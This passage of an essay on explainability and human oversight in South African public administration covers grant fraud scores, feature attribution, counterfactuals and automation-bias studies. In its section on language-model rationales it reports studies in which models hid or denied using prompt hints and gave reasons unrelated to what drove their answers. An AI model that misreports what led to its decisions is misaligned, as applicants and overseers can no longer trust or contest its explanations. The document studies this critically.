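SASSA could fully explain Nomsa's refusal in two sentences, because its software only adds up her deposits and compares the total with R624. An agency that uses a statistical model has more to explain. It can describe the model or one person's result, before or after it acts, and different techniques can give different explanations of the same decision. These explanations may all be true, but some give the person nothing to dispute.

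### Timing, scope and readers

Novazi calls explanations given before a decision ex ante and those given after it ex post. For example, an agency might score grant recipients for fraud risk and pause payment to anyone at or above a cut-off. Before scoring anybody, it could publish the facts the model uses, the cut-off and the error rate. People could then object to the whole system in advance, for instance by pointing out that many poor families share a bank account. After pausing a woman's payment, the agency could tell her which facts raised her score. Once it has scored her, it could also explain the result before pausing her payment, and the notice that PAJA normally requires is a good occasion to do so.

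To contest a decision, people usually need to know both how the system works and why it reached that decision in their case. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, treats both as preconditions. If the woman knows only that a shared account raised her score, she can check whether the entry is true. If she also knows that the model treats all shared accounts alike, she can argue that an account she shares with her disabled mother should not count.

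Other readers have different questions:

| Reader | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Is this right, and what can I do about it? | The facts held about her, how each one counted and how to correct them |
| Caseworker | Should I depart from the score here? | The same facts, the documents behind them and the kinds of case the model often gets wrong |
| Auditor | Does the system work, and for whom does it fail? | Test results by group, training data, logs and a history of changes |
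| Court | Was the decision lawful? | The agency's reasons, the legal rule and a record of what the software did at the time |

Only an auditor could discover that a model flags seasonal workers twice as often as everyone else, since no individual decision letter would show it. But the auditor's test results would be of little use to a woman whose payment has stopped.

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 European experts about a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm. The experts considered the algorithm first from the perspective of a fictional recipient it had flagged, then from the agency's. Schmude and colleagues note that policy texts tend not to specify whether to explain the system or the individual case, or whether to do so before or after the decision. The South African draft policy also left both questions open.

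### "Sufficient" explainability and transparency

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies adopted two principles in the draft, "sufficient explainability" and "sufficient transparency". Explainability means that people can understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Transparency means that users and others can see how a system works, what data it uses, how it decides and what effects it may have. The definitions overlap because both cover how a system reaches decisions.

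Developers and the organisations using their systems would have had to make outputs sufficiently explainable, especially in credit scoring, law enforcement and health care. Public-sector systems would have had to meet a higher standard. The department also wanted public-sector and high-risk systems to be auditable and each institution to name an accountable official or entity. It wanted organisations to send a plain-language notice to anyone affected by an automated decision.

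The notice would have been the most useful of these duties, because POPIA has no clear equivalent. Unlike section 71, it did not depend on a profile, so it could have covered people refused because of a simple database match, provided the software counted as AI.

Whether information is "sufficient" depends on its purpose. Section 71(3) of POPIA requires enough information about the "underlying logic" for a person to make representations. The department also mentioned challenges to decisions, but it said this part of the draft was meant to build public trust in AI, which a friendly letter might do without explaining anything.

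The department also repeatedly asked for "clear, understandable outputs". "Application declined" meets that wording, and a vendor could argue that it is enough, even though the surrounding text shows that the department wanted people to understand how the system reached its decision.

The draft was also unclear about who would have owed the explanation. One passage put the duty on developers and deploying organisations, and another put it on developers alone. A foreign developer knows nothing about the applicant and can't explain why a South African agency chose its cut-off, so the agency has to do that. The draft also held public bodies to a higher standard but did not define the ordinary one.

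Some of this vagueness was deliberate, since the department planned to publish guidelines later. An X-ray score and a bank check need different explanations, so a single national formula would not suit both. But the department could have specified the purpose of an explanation, for example by requiring enough information to contest the decision, and let each sector decide the form.

In the draft's most awkward passage, the department reasoned that "advanced and sensitive systems" may be black boxes, so South Africa should choose carefully which uses need regulatory oversight and "not reject every system which does not have transparent processes". Some tolerance is sensible for uses that need no explanation, such as sorting an agency's incoming post. But the passage bases tolerance on how advanced and sensitive a system is, and people often most need to contest the decisions of sensitive systems.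 The passage also conflicts with the higher standard for public bodies, and the draft did not settle which would prevail when a public body buys an opaque system.

European guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Schmude and colleagues summarise them, deal with this better. If nobody can explain a black box's output, the organisation must take other measures, such as keeping traceable records and allowing audits. The South African draft already required audits of public-sector and high-risk systems, but it did not present them as a condition for using an opaque system. The people redrafting the policy could add that condition.

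### A fraud score that people can check by hand

The simplest way to produce an explanation is to use a model that people can read. Suppose the agency calculates its fraud score like this:

score = −3 + 1.2 × unexplained deposits + 0.8 × address changes + 1.5 × shared bank account

The agency converts the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) and pauses payment if the probability is at least 0.5, which means a score of 0 or higher. A recipient called Lerato has one unexplained deposit, has moved once and shares a bank account. Her score is −3 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of about 0.62, so the agency pauses her grant.

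Points tables and short decision trees are just as easy to check, though all such models become harder to follow as they grow. Nobody can really follow a formula with 300 factors, even if the agency publishes every number in it.

A readable formula can still be wrong. The weight of 1.5 for a shared account presumably comes from past investigations. If investigators mostly looked into households that shared accounts, they would have found more fraud there, whether or not it was more common. An auditor who can read the formula can at least see this weight and question it. Lerato's score of 0.62 doesn't mean that she probably committed fraud, unless the agency has checked that about 62 of every 100 people with that score did.

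### Feature attribution

When a model is too complicated to read, software can estimate how much each fact contributed to its output. Many of these estimates use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here they divide the difference between Lerato's result and a baseline among the facts the model used.

The difficulty is that a fact's contribution depends on which others the model has already counted. Someone with none of the three factors has a probability of 0.05. Adding the unexplained deposit first raises this by 9 percentage points, but adding it last raises it by 29. The Shapley value is the average increase over every possible order:

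φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of facts, S is any set of facts that leaves out fact i, and |S| is the number of facts in that set. v(S) is the model's result when only the facts in S count. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those facts come before i, and the sum runs over all such sets. For Lerato, the deposit contributes 19.7 percentage points, the address change 12.9 and the shared account 24.9. Together with the baseline of 4.7%, they add up to her result of 62.2%. Three facts have eight possible combinations, but 50 have more than a quadrillion, so software usually has to approximate the contributions.

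Somebody also has to choose the baseline. The agency could compare Lerato with the average recipient instead of with someone who has none of the factors. Suppose recipients average 0.2 unexplained deposits and 0.9 address changes, and 60% share an account. The table shows how many points each factor then adds to her score, before the conversion to a probability.

| Factor | Compared with someone who has none of the factors | Compared with the average recipient |
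|---|---|---|
| Unexplained deposit | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Address change | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Shared account | 1.50 | 0.60 |

Both columns are correct, although the main factor is the shared account in one and the deposit in the other. A letter that names "the main factor" without giving the comparison leaves out information Lerato needs.

Disagreements like this are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between the rankings of supposedly interchangeable methods was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. According to the paper, methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, so an auditor should check that the methods share a baseline before concluding that one is wrong.

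An attribution can also misdescribe the model, whatever the baseline. Researchers test an attribution's "faithfulness" by changing the facts it ranks as important and measuring whether the model's output changes accordingly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) includes one such measure, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the attribution matches the model's behaviour completely.

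*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers altered these features directly and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered had a correlation with the measured effects of 0.26 with a linear model and 0.28 with a small neural network. Its estimates of whether a feature pushed the result up or down showed no significant correlation in either case.

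These figures are for internal features of a language model, not facts like a change of address, so they don't carry over to a benefit or fraud score. They should still concern an agency that plans to let a language model decide cases and then explain its decisions with SHAP. If SHAP got the direction of a fact's effect wrong, the agency's letter would tell someone that the fact counted against her when it helped her.

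### Counterfactuals and the agency's choice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. It needs no access to the inside of the model, because software can simply try different inputs. Lerato's case has three obvious ones:

| Change | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No unexplained deposit | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| No address change | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| No shared account | −1.0 | 0.27 |

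Each change brings her below the cut-off, so the agency can choose which of three true explanations to send. Software that looks for the smallest change in the score would choose the address, because it adds the fewest points. Lerato did move, so she would conclude that she had nothing to dispute. If the shared-account entry is a mistake by the bank, she would never find out, although correcting it would restart her grant.

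In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe the Rashomon problem, which is that one decision can have many counterfactual explanations. They distinguish recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time, from contesting a decision that has already gone wrong. Recourse depends on facts the person can change, whereas a discrimination claim often depends on facts they can't, such as race or age, so the same counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

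The agency and the recipient also have opposing interests when she contests a decision. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for a decision-maker's habit of picking whichever true explanation suits it. Sending every counterfactual to prevent this is impractical for larger models. Lerato's three factors can change in seven combinations, but 14 factors can change in 16,383.

They propose letting people put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. This would take the choice away from the agency. It would also cost money, and unlimited questions could expose private information or allow someone to reconstruct the model. Four well-chosen questions would reveal Lerato's whole formula if the system answered with exact scores.

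For plain mistakes in the data, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler step of showing people the record and asking whether it is correct. Since there are only three factors, the agency could list them all in one letter, with the points each added. Lerato would then see the bank's mistake without guessing which question would reveal it.

### Rationales written by language models

A language model can turn Lerato's three factors into a fluent letter, and an official can compare the letter with the formula. Letting the model both decide the case and write the explanation is riskier, because the explanation may not describe what led to the decision.

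In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint in the prompt, such as the user's preferred answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Young then checked how often each model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

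The result for final answers matters more for public services, because a refused applicant would get the answer and not the model's working notes. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working notes but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. Young interprets the gap as models recognising the hint and suppressing it, but a keyword search can't establish this, since answers are shorter and leave out much else. The overall acknowledgement rate also varied by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same cases.

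The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports the same problem without planted hints: models change their answers when someone reorders the options, then give a logical-sounding reason that has nothing to do with the order. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models denied seeing hints they had evidently used.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is a fair point about research methods, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. But it wouldn't help an agency much. If an irrelevant fact changed the result and the decision letter left it out, the applicant has lost her best ground for challenging the decision.

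An agency could at least catch some false letters. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes testing a model's explanation by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. If Lerato's letter gives the shared account as the deciding factor, the agency can rerun her case with a separate account. If the model still flags her, the letter is wrong. But a letter can pass and still leave out other factors that mattered, since any of Lerato's three factors would pass.

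### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The evidence that explanations can teach people something is stronger than the evidence that they help people overturn decisions. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 US adults to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the public pension. Participants practised on ten cases and then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, a third got informative explanations of the right answer, a third got "placebic" explanations with no new information, and a third got none.

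People who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had read empty ones. Compared with people who had read nothing, they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in errors fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Participants found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones, so an agency that judges its refusal letters by a satisfaction survey could send out empty ones without noticing. It would learn more by asking recipients which fact they would dispute and how.

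Officials may respond to explanations too. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI assistance, and with AI assistance plus an explanation of possible bias. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so the experiment tests how people react to such figures, not whether a real system could supply accurate ones. It also didn't include prisoners trying to contest the result.

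Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt that the usual explanation techniques can give people strong grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose an attribution shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. This suggests that the model is wrong about some people like her but doesn't show that the model is wrong about her, so the bank can admit the oddity and still refuse the loan.

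They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards, and all of them could apply to Lerato:

- Incorrect facts. The bank recorded a shared account by mistake.
- Overruling evidence that the model ignored. A letter from an insurer shows that the deposit was a funeral payout.
- Equally good models that disagree. A second formula that was just as accurate on past cases gives her a score of −0.2, so she was flagged only because the agency happened to pick the first.

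Lerato can find the first two herself once she knows what the agency holds against her. Only the agency or an auditor can find the third, because she cannot build a rival model. Freiesleben and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, and they do not count how many real decisions such evidence would reverse. It matches the SRD grant cases well, where the rule against new evidence on appeal excludes the kind of evidence that would overturn the software's decision.

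### Readable models or validated ones

The department's reference list for the draft included *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The draft's passage on black boxes goes against the paper's advice to use readable models instead. An explanation that doesn't always match an opaque model is wrong for some of the people who receive it, and if it did always match, the agency could use it in place of the model. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured records, such as deposits and addresses.

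The main reply, set out by Huang and Grote, is that people need a model to be accurate more than they need to understand how it works. On this view, a model's reliability depends on its track record. If it performs well on a large test set of people similar to those it will score, its opacity doesn't affect whether it works. Experts should test the model and publish the results because ordinary people can't test it themselves, much as patients rely on a regulator to test medicines.

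The resemblance condition is hard to meet. A fraud model that passed its tests last year may fail once banks change how they label deposits, so someone has to keep checking it. Huang and Grote also object that relying on validation alone gives the individual no part in the process. Lerato would learn that the model is 95% accurate, which doesn't address her belief that her case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

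In South Africa, PAJA already requires an administrator to give reasons whether or not software was involved. This weakens the objection, also raised by some critics, that explanation duties hold software to a stricter standard than people, whose thinking is opaque too.

The disagreement depends partly on how often people can get mistakes corrected, because a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy only where people can use its explanations. Suppose a readable model wrongly pauses 50,000 grants and an opaque one wrongly pauses 40,000. If a third of the people affected by the readable model use its explanations to get the mistake corrected, about 33,000 grants stay wrongly paused. If only a tenth succeed against the opaque model, 36,000 do, so the readable model does less harm. But if appeals against either model succeeded as rarely as they do for the SRD grant, where the tribunal reverses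 about one refusal in 90, the opaque model would leave almost 10,000 fewer people with wrongly paused grants.

A readable model is the better default for decisions based on a few recorded facts. An agency that wants to use an opaque model should have to show how much more accurate that model is on South African data, and how the agency will still give each person reasons. The case for readable models is weaker for X-rays, because nobody has a short formula for recognising tuberculosis in an image. Readable rules still need testing, as the High Court found SASSA's bank check unreasonable even though the rule is very easy to read.

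### Languages, data and text messages

The department noted in the draft that South Africa has 12 official languages, and that many people can't use digital services because of poor connectivity, cost or limited digital skills. The draft's passages on explainability address neither language nor access. Someone who reads only Xitsonga can't understand a notice in English, however plainly it is written, and someone without data can't open a link to an online explanation.

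Foreign research is a poor guide to what counts as an explanation in South Africa. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) describes a study in which 839 people judged explanations in six scenarios, and concludes that one kind of explanation doesn't suit everyone. The participants all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. If the conclusion holds even for that group, a South African agency has to test its notices on its own recipients, in their languages.

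A text message reaches people without data, but a single one holds only 160 characters. Lerato's could read:

> Grant paused. We found: R900 deposit 4 June; new address 2 May; bank account shared. Any wrong? Reply free by 30 June or visit an office. Ref 4471

This message is 146 characters long and lists every factor rather than one the agency chose for her. It leaves out the word "fraud" because other people may read messages on a shared phone. But it doesn't give the rule or the reasoning, so it probably falls short of adequate reasons under PAJA. The agency would still have to provide adequate reasons on paper, by phone or at an office.

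A single SMS holds less text in some languages because any letter outside the basic SMS alphabet, such as the š in Sepedi or the ḓ in Tshivenda, reduces the limit to 70 characters. The agency can pay for longer messages, or drop the marks and risk confusing people. An explanation in South African Sign Language, the twelfth official language, requires an interpreter or a video, which uses data.

Readable models also make translations easier to check. The agency could explain Lerato's three factors with three standard sentences, and human translators could check all 33 versions in the 11 written languages in a day. The department instead proposed real-time translation by AI. If a language model writes and translates each letter from scratch, nobody can check the wording in advance, and a mistranslated reason may lead someone to fetch the wrong document.

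Recipients without mobile data could ask an official at a grant office Huang and Grote's what-if questions. The official would need time to listen, access to the score and its inputs, and a way to rerun the case with corrected facts.

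## What makes human oversight effective

An official who opens Lerato's file, sees that the bank recorded her account wrongly and restarts her grant is exercising human oversight. A manager who decides that the agency won't use fraud scores at all is also exercising it. These kinds of oversight catch different mistakes and cost very different amounts, so a duty of "human oversight" is hard to apply until someone specifies which kind it requires.

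### Four forms of oversight

A "human in the loop" usually means a person who must approve an output before it takes effect. If the software recommends pausing Lerato's grant, nothing happens until an official agrees. This can spare her a missed payment, but the agency has to pay someone to review every case, including those the software gets right.

In monitoring with power to intervene, one person supervises many decisions as the software makes them. A supervisor might notice that pauses have tripled since Monday because a bank changed how it labels deposits, and stop the run. But she would be very unlikely to notice a mistake about one woman's account.

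Review on appeal happens after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. Reviewers spend their time on cases where someone believes there is a mistake, and that person can supply evidence that was not available to the software. Appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal.

The person who controls a system's design and shutdown chooses the facts the model uses, sets the cut-off and can withdraw the system. If that person stops the model from counting shared accounts, every family with a shared account benefits, including those that don't appeal. But designers don't normally read individual files, so they need reports from people who do.

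The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly places human judgement at the design stage, during real-time monitoring and after the decision.

### The wording of the draft policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies labelled all of these "human-in-the-loop" in section 9.6.1 of the withdrawn draft, without distinguishing between them.

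The department wrote that AI "should not replace human decision-making, particularly in critical government functions". Paying social grants is surely a critical function, so taken literally, this would have required SASSA to stop letting software refuse applicants. The department also wanted frameworks that "prioritize human judgment", so it may have meant only that an official's decision prevails when it differs from the software's. This would not affect applicants whose cases no official sees.

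The department also wanted specific thresholds for human intervention, "even for high-risk areas". The word "even" is odd, because most people would expect thresholds in high-risk areas first. A threshold could work well if, for example, software could approve applications on its own but had to pass a refusal to an official whenever a single deposit put the applicant over the limit. But cases that don't trigger intervention get no individual attention, which is hard to reconcile with the same section's demand that critical systems "always" remain under human control. The department's proposal to study acceptable thresholds regularly and publish them was more useful, because outsiders could have debated the actual numbers.

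Critical systems would also have needed "safety brakes". The purpose of a brake is obvious for a water pump, but in a grant system somebody has to decide what it stops, because switching off the eligibility software could also stop payments to everyone who depends on them. A sensible brake would halt new refusals while payments to last month's recipients continued.

Finally, consumers were to have the option of dealing with a human "where feasible". A grant applicant isn't obviously a consumer, and the human might be a call-centre worker who can only read the refusal aloud from a screen. An agency that has closed its counters could also truthfully say that offering a person is no longer feasible. Still, the option is valuable for someone like Nomsa, who could tell an official about her aunt's bus fare even if the online form had no box for it.

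### Why training on human feedback is not review

The department listed reinforcement learning with human feedback as a form of human in the loop. Developers use this technique mainly to train language models:

1. People compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher on the second.

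All of this normally happens before an agency uses the model on anyone. The people who compared the answers may live in another country, and they have never seen Nomsa's application. Their preferences affect how the model tends to answer, but they are not there to correct it if it misreads her aunt's R300 in June, so they are not supervising how it handles her application.

The technique is useful for controlling design, but the department's wording for it is dangerous. Under that wording, a vendor could sell an agency a chatbot that refuses applications entirely by itself and claim that it had a human in the loop because people once rated its answers.

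### Conditions of meaningful review and how to test them

A person who reviews individual decisions can be effective only if she has the authority to change the outcome, the competence to recognise a mistake, enough information and time, and the freedom to disagree without being penalised. The department's wording arguably covers authority, and elsewhere in the draft the department proposed setting levels of competence for people who oversee high-stakes AI. Section 9.6.1 does not cover information, time or the freedom to disagree.

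An agency can easily claim that its reviewers meet these conditions, so each one needs a test that an outsider could check.

| Condition | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Authority | Count how many of the reviewer's changes take effect, and how many a manager later reverses |
| Competence | Plant errors in her queue and count how many she catches, and how many sound decisions she overturns |
| Information | Check the logs to see whether she opened documents that the software did not use |
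| Time | Compare the minutes she spends on each file with what an unhurried expert needs, and see whether she catches less when the queue grows |
| Freedom to disagree | Compare the steps needed to accept and to reject an output, and see whether overrides fall after managers set targets |

The last condition is easy to overlook. A clerk may formally have full authority to reverse a refusal but still have strong reasons not to. Suppose she can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph and get a signature to reverse it. An auditor may ask her why she approved someone who turned out to be ineligible, but she will probably never hear about a refusal she wrongly confirmed.

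The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the simplest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are changing the right decisions. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 refusals are wrong. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors and overturn no correct refusals will change 3,000 decisions, a rate of 3%. Reviewers who overturn 3% of the refusals at random will also change 3,000, but only about 300 of those will be errors.

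An agency can distinguish the two groups by planting errors. It takes closed files for which it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong output to some of them and mixes the files into the queue, with a safeguard so that no real applicant is affected. The number of planted errors has to be reasonably large, because even if a team catches 15 of 50, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

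### Automation bias among clinicians and officials

Researchers have run tests of this kind mostly on doctors, looking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Very experienced readers were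 more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion, but they still misrated more than half of these mammograms.

The researchers invented the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients but would also give readers less reason to stay alert.

Training doesn't seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9%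 for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the recommendations they were offered contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

The trial is weaker evidence of automation bias than its title suggests. The comparison group had correct advice for every case, so part of the gap may come from good advice that the other doctors didn't get. Showing that bad advice does harm requires a comparison with people's unaided performance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study that made this comparison with 223 health professionals. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy below what it was without advice.

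That review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations don't consistently help. Explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An agency that gives caseworkers an explanation of each fraud score should therefore test whether the explanations help them catch more errors.

Better design can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't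 show which of them worked. If the traffic light helped, the improvement relied partly on the other models, and this safeguard would fail whenever they made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

The evidence on public officials is more mixed. An article in The Parliament Magazine that argues for compulsory tests of oversight cites child-welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but also failures to prevent discriminatory decisions in policing and sentencing. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Child-welfare workers may do better because they often know things about a family that the software doesn't. A clerk who sees only the same deposit total as the software lacks that extra information.

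### Oversight and discrimination

Overseers can also fail by rejecting good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that involved repaying a loan, then used the results to train software to predict who would perform well.

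They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the participants had no software. Another third had a "fair" version that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" version that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. They told participants which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

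Participants were as likely to follow the generic version of the software as the fair one, so the warning made no apparent difference. Without software, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet participants did not follow either version closely. Even when the software rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants were confident enough to overrule the software, but they often did so to choose the kind of person they already preferred.

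The experiment rewarded people for picking good performers, not for being fair, so it may understate how much an official with a legal duty of fairness would care about a biased system. But the incentive is realistic for companies. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

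Under a policy that human judgement should prevail, some officials will overrule a fair system out of prejudice if they don't have to give reasons. An agency should therefore check its reviewers' overrides for bias, for example by comparing how often they reverse the system's refusals for speakers of different languages.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at the job because the software usually does it for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the large bowel. One standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of these examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

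In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate was 28.4% in the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% in the 648 later ones. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later examinations.

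This was an observational study, and the patients in the two periods differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

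| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the only statistically significant improvement was among inexperienced doctors while they used the software. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is compatible with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies used different measures, so the comparison is rough. The Polish doctors also switched between days with and without the software, and may have looked less carefully on the days without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, calls the results of another study reassuring too.

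Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but not an established effect of using such software. A grant agency could face a different problem, because an official who has only ever confirmed a computer's refusals may never have learned to assess an application. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying a precaution that psychologists call cognitive forcing. In one version, the reviewer has to record her own decision before she sees the software's. This keeps her in practice and shows how often she reaches the same decision independently, but it takes longer than checking the software's answer.

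### The cost of reviewing 100,000 refusals

Suppose software refuses 100,000 applications and 10% of the refusals are wrong. If reviewers look at every file and catch 30% of the errors, they correct 3,000 refusals, and 7,000 people still go without money they should have received.

At six minutes a file, this takes 10,000 hours, or a month's work for about 63 full-time staff. At 30 minutes a file, it takes 50,000 hours and about 313 staff. SASSA refuses roughly 6.5 million applications a month, so spending even six minutes on each would require about 4,000 reviewers. Van Eeden's warning of administrative paralysis is reasonable if human intervention means reading every refused application every month.

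An agency can review only a random sample of cases, only the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong, or only appeals. The table compares these options using invented rates. In this example, reviewers catch 30% of the errors in the files they read if they spend six minutes on each, and 60% if they spend 30 minutes. The 20,000 most doubtful cases contain 6,000 of the example's 10,000 errors, and 20% of wrongly refused people appeal, compared with 5% of those rightly refused.

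| Files reviewed | Minutes per file | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| All 100,000 | 30 | 50,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Random sample of 2,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 120 | 9,880 |
| 20,000 doubtful cases | 30 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| 6,500 appeals | 30 | 3,250 | 1,200 | 8,800 |

Reviewing the doubtful cases carefully corrects 600 more errors than skimming everything in the same number of hours. The Berlin research institute HIIG concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. But the agency has to know which cases are doubtful. For a bank check, these might be applicants who exceeded the limit only because of one unusual deposit. If the agency picked the 20,000 files at random, they would contain only 2,000 errors and the reviewers would correct 1,200.

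Reviewing appeals corrects more wrong decisions per hour of staff time than other forms of human oversight, because people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than those who were rightly refused. This works only if the reviewer can consider new evidence, which the tribunal for the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant can't do.

The random sample could help the most people, despite its poor result in the table. Suppose that 80 of the 120 errors that reviewers find have the same cause, such as counting one-off gifts as income. If the software has the data to recognise such gifts, the agency can change the rule and rerun all 100,000 refusals. If the errors that reviewers missed have similar causes, this would correct about 6,700 errors, more than the agency would correct by reviewing individual files for 50,000 hours. This only works if the people who review the sample can get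 the rule changed.

An agency would do best to combine three kinds of review: ongoing checks of a small sample to find faulty rules, an official's decision before any doubtful refusal, and a proper hearing on appeal. Reading every file makes sense when there are few files and a mistake would be very serious.

### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green (2021), a researcher on algorithmic fairness, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 such policies, including POPIA, and argues roughly as follows:

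1. Governments rely on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable.
2. The evidence shows that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore provide false reassurance, and agencies adopt faulty systems that they could not otherwise have defended.
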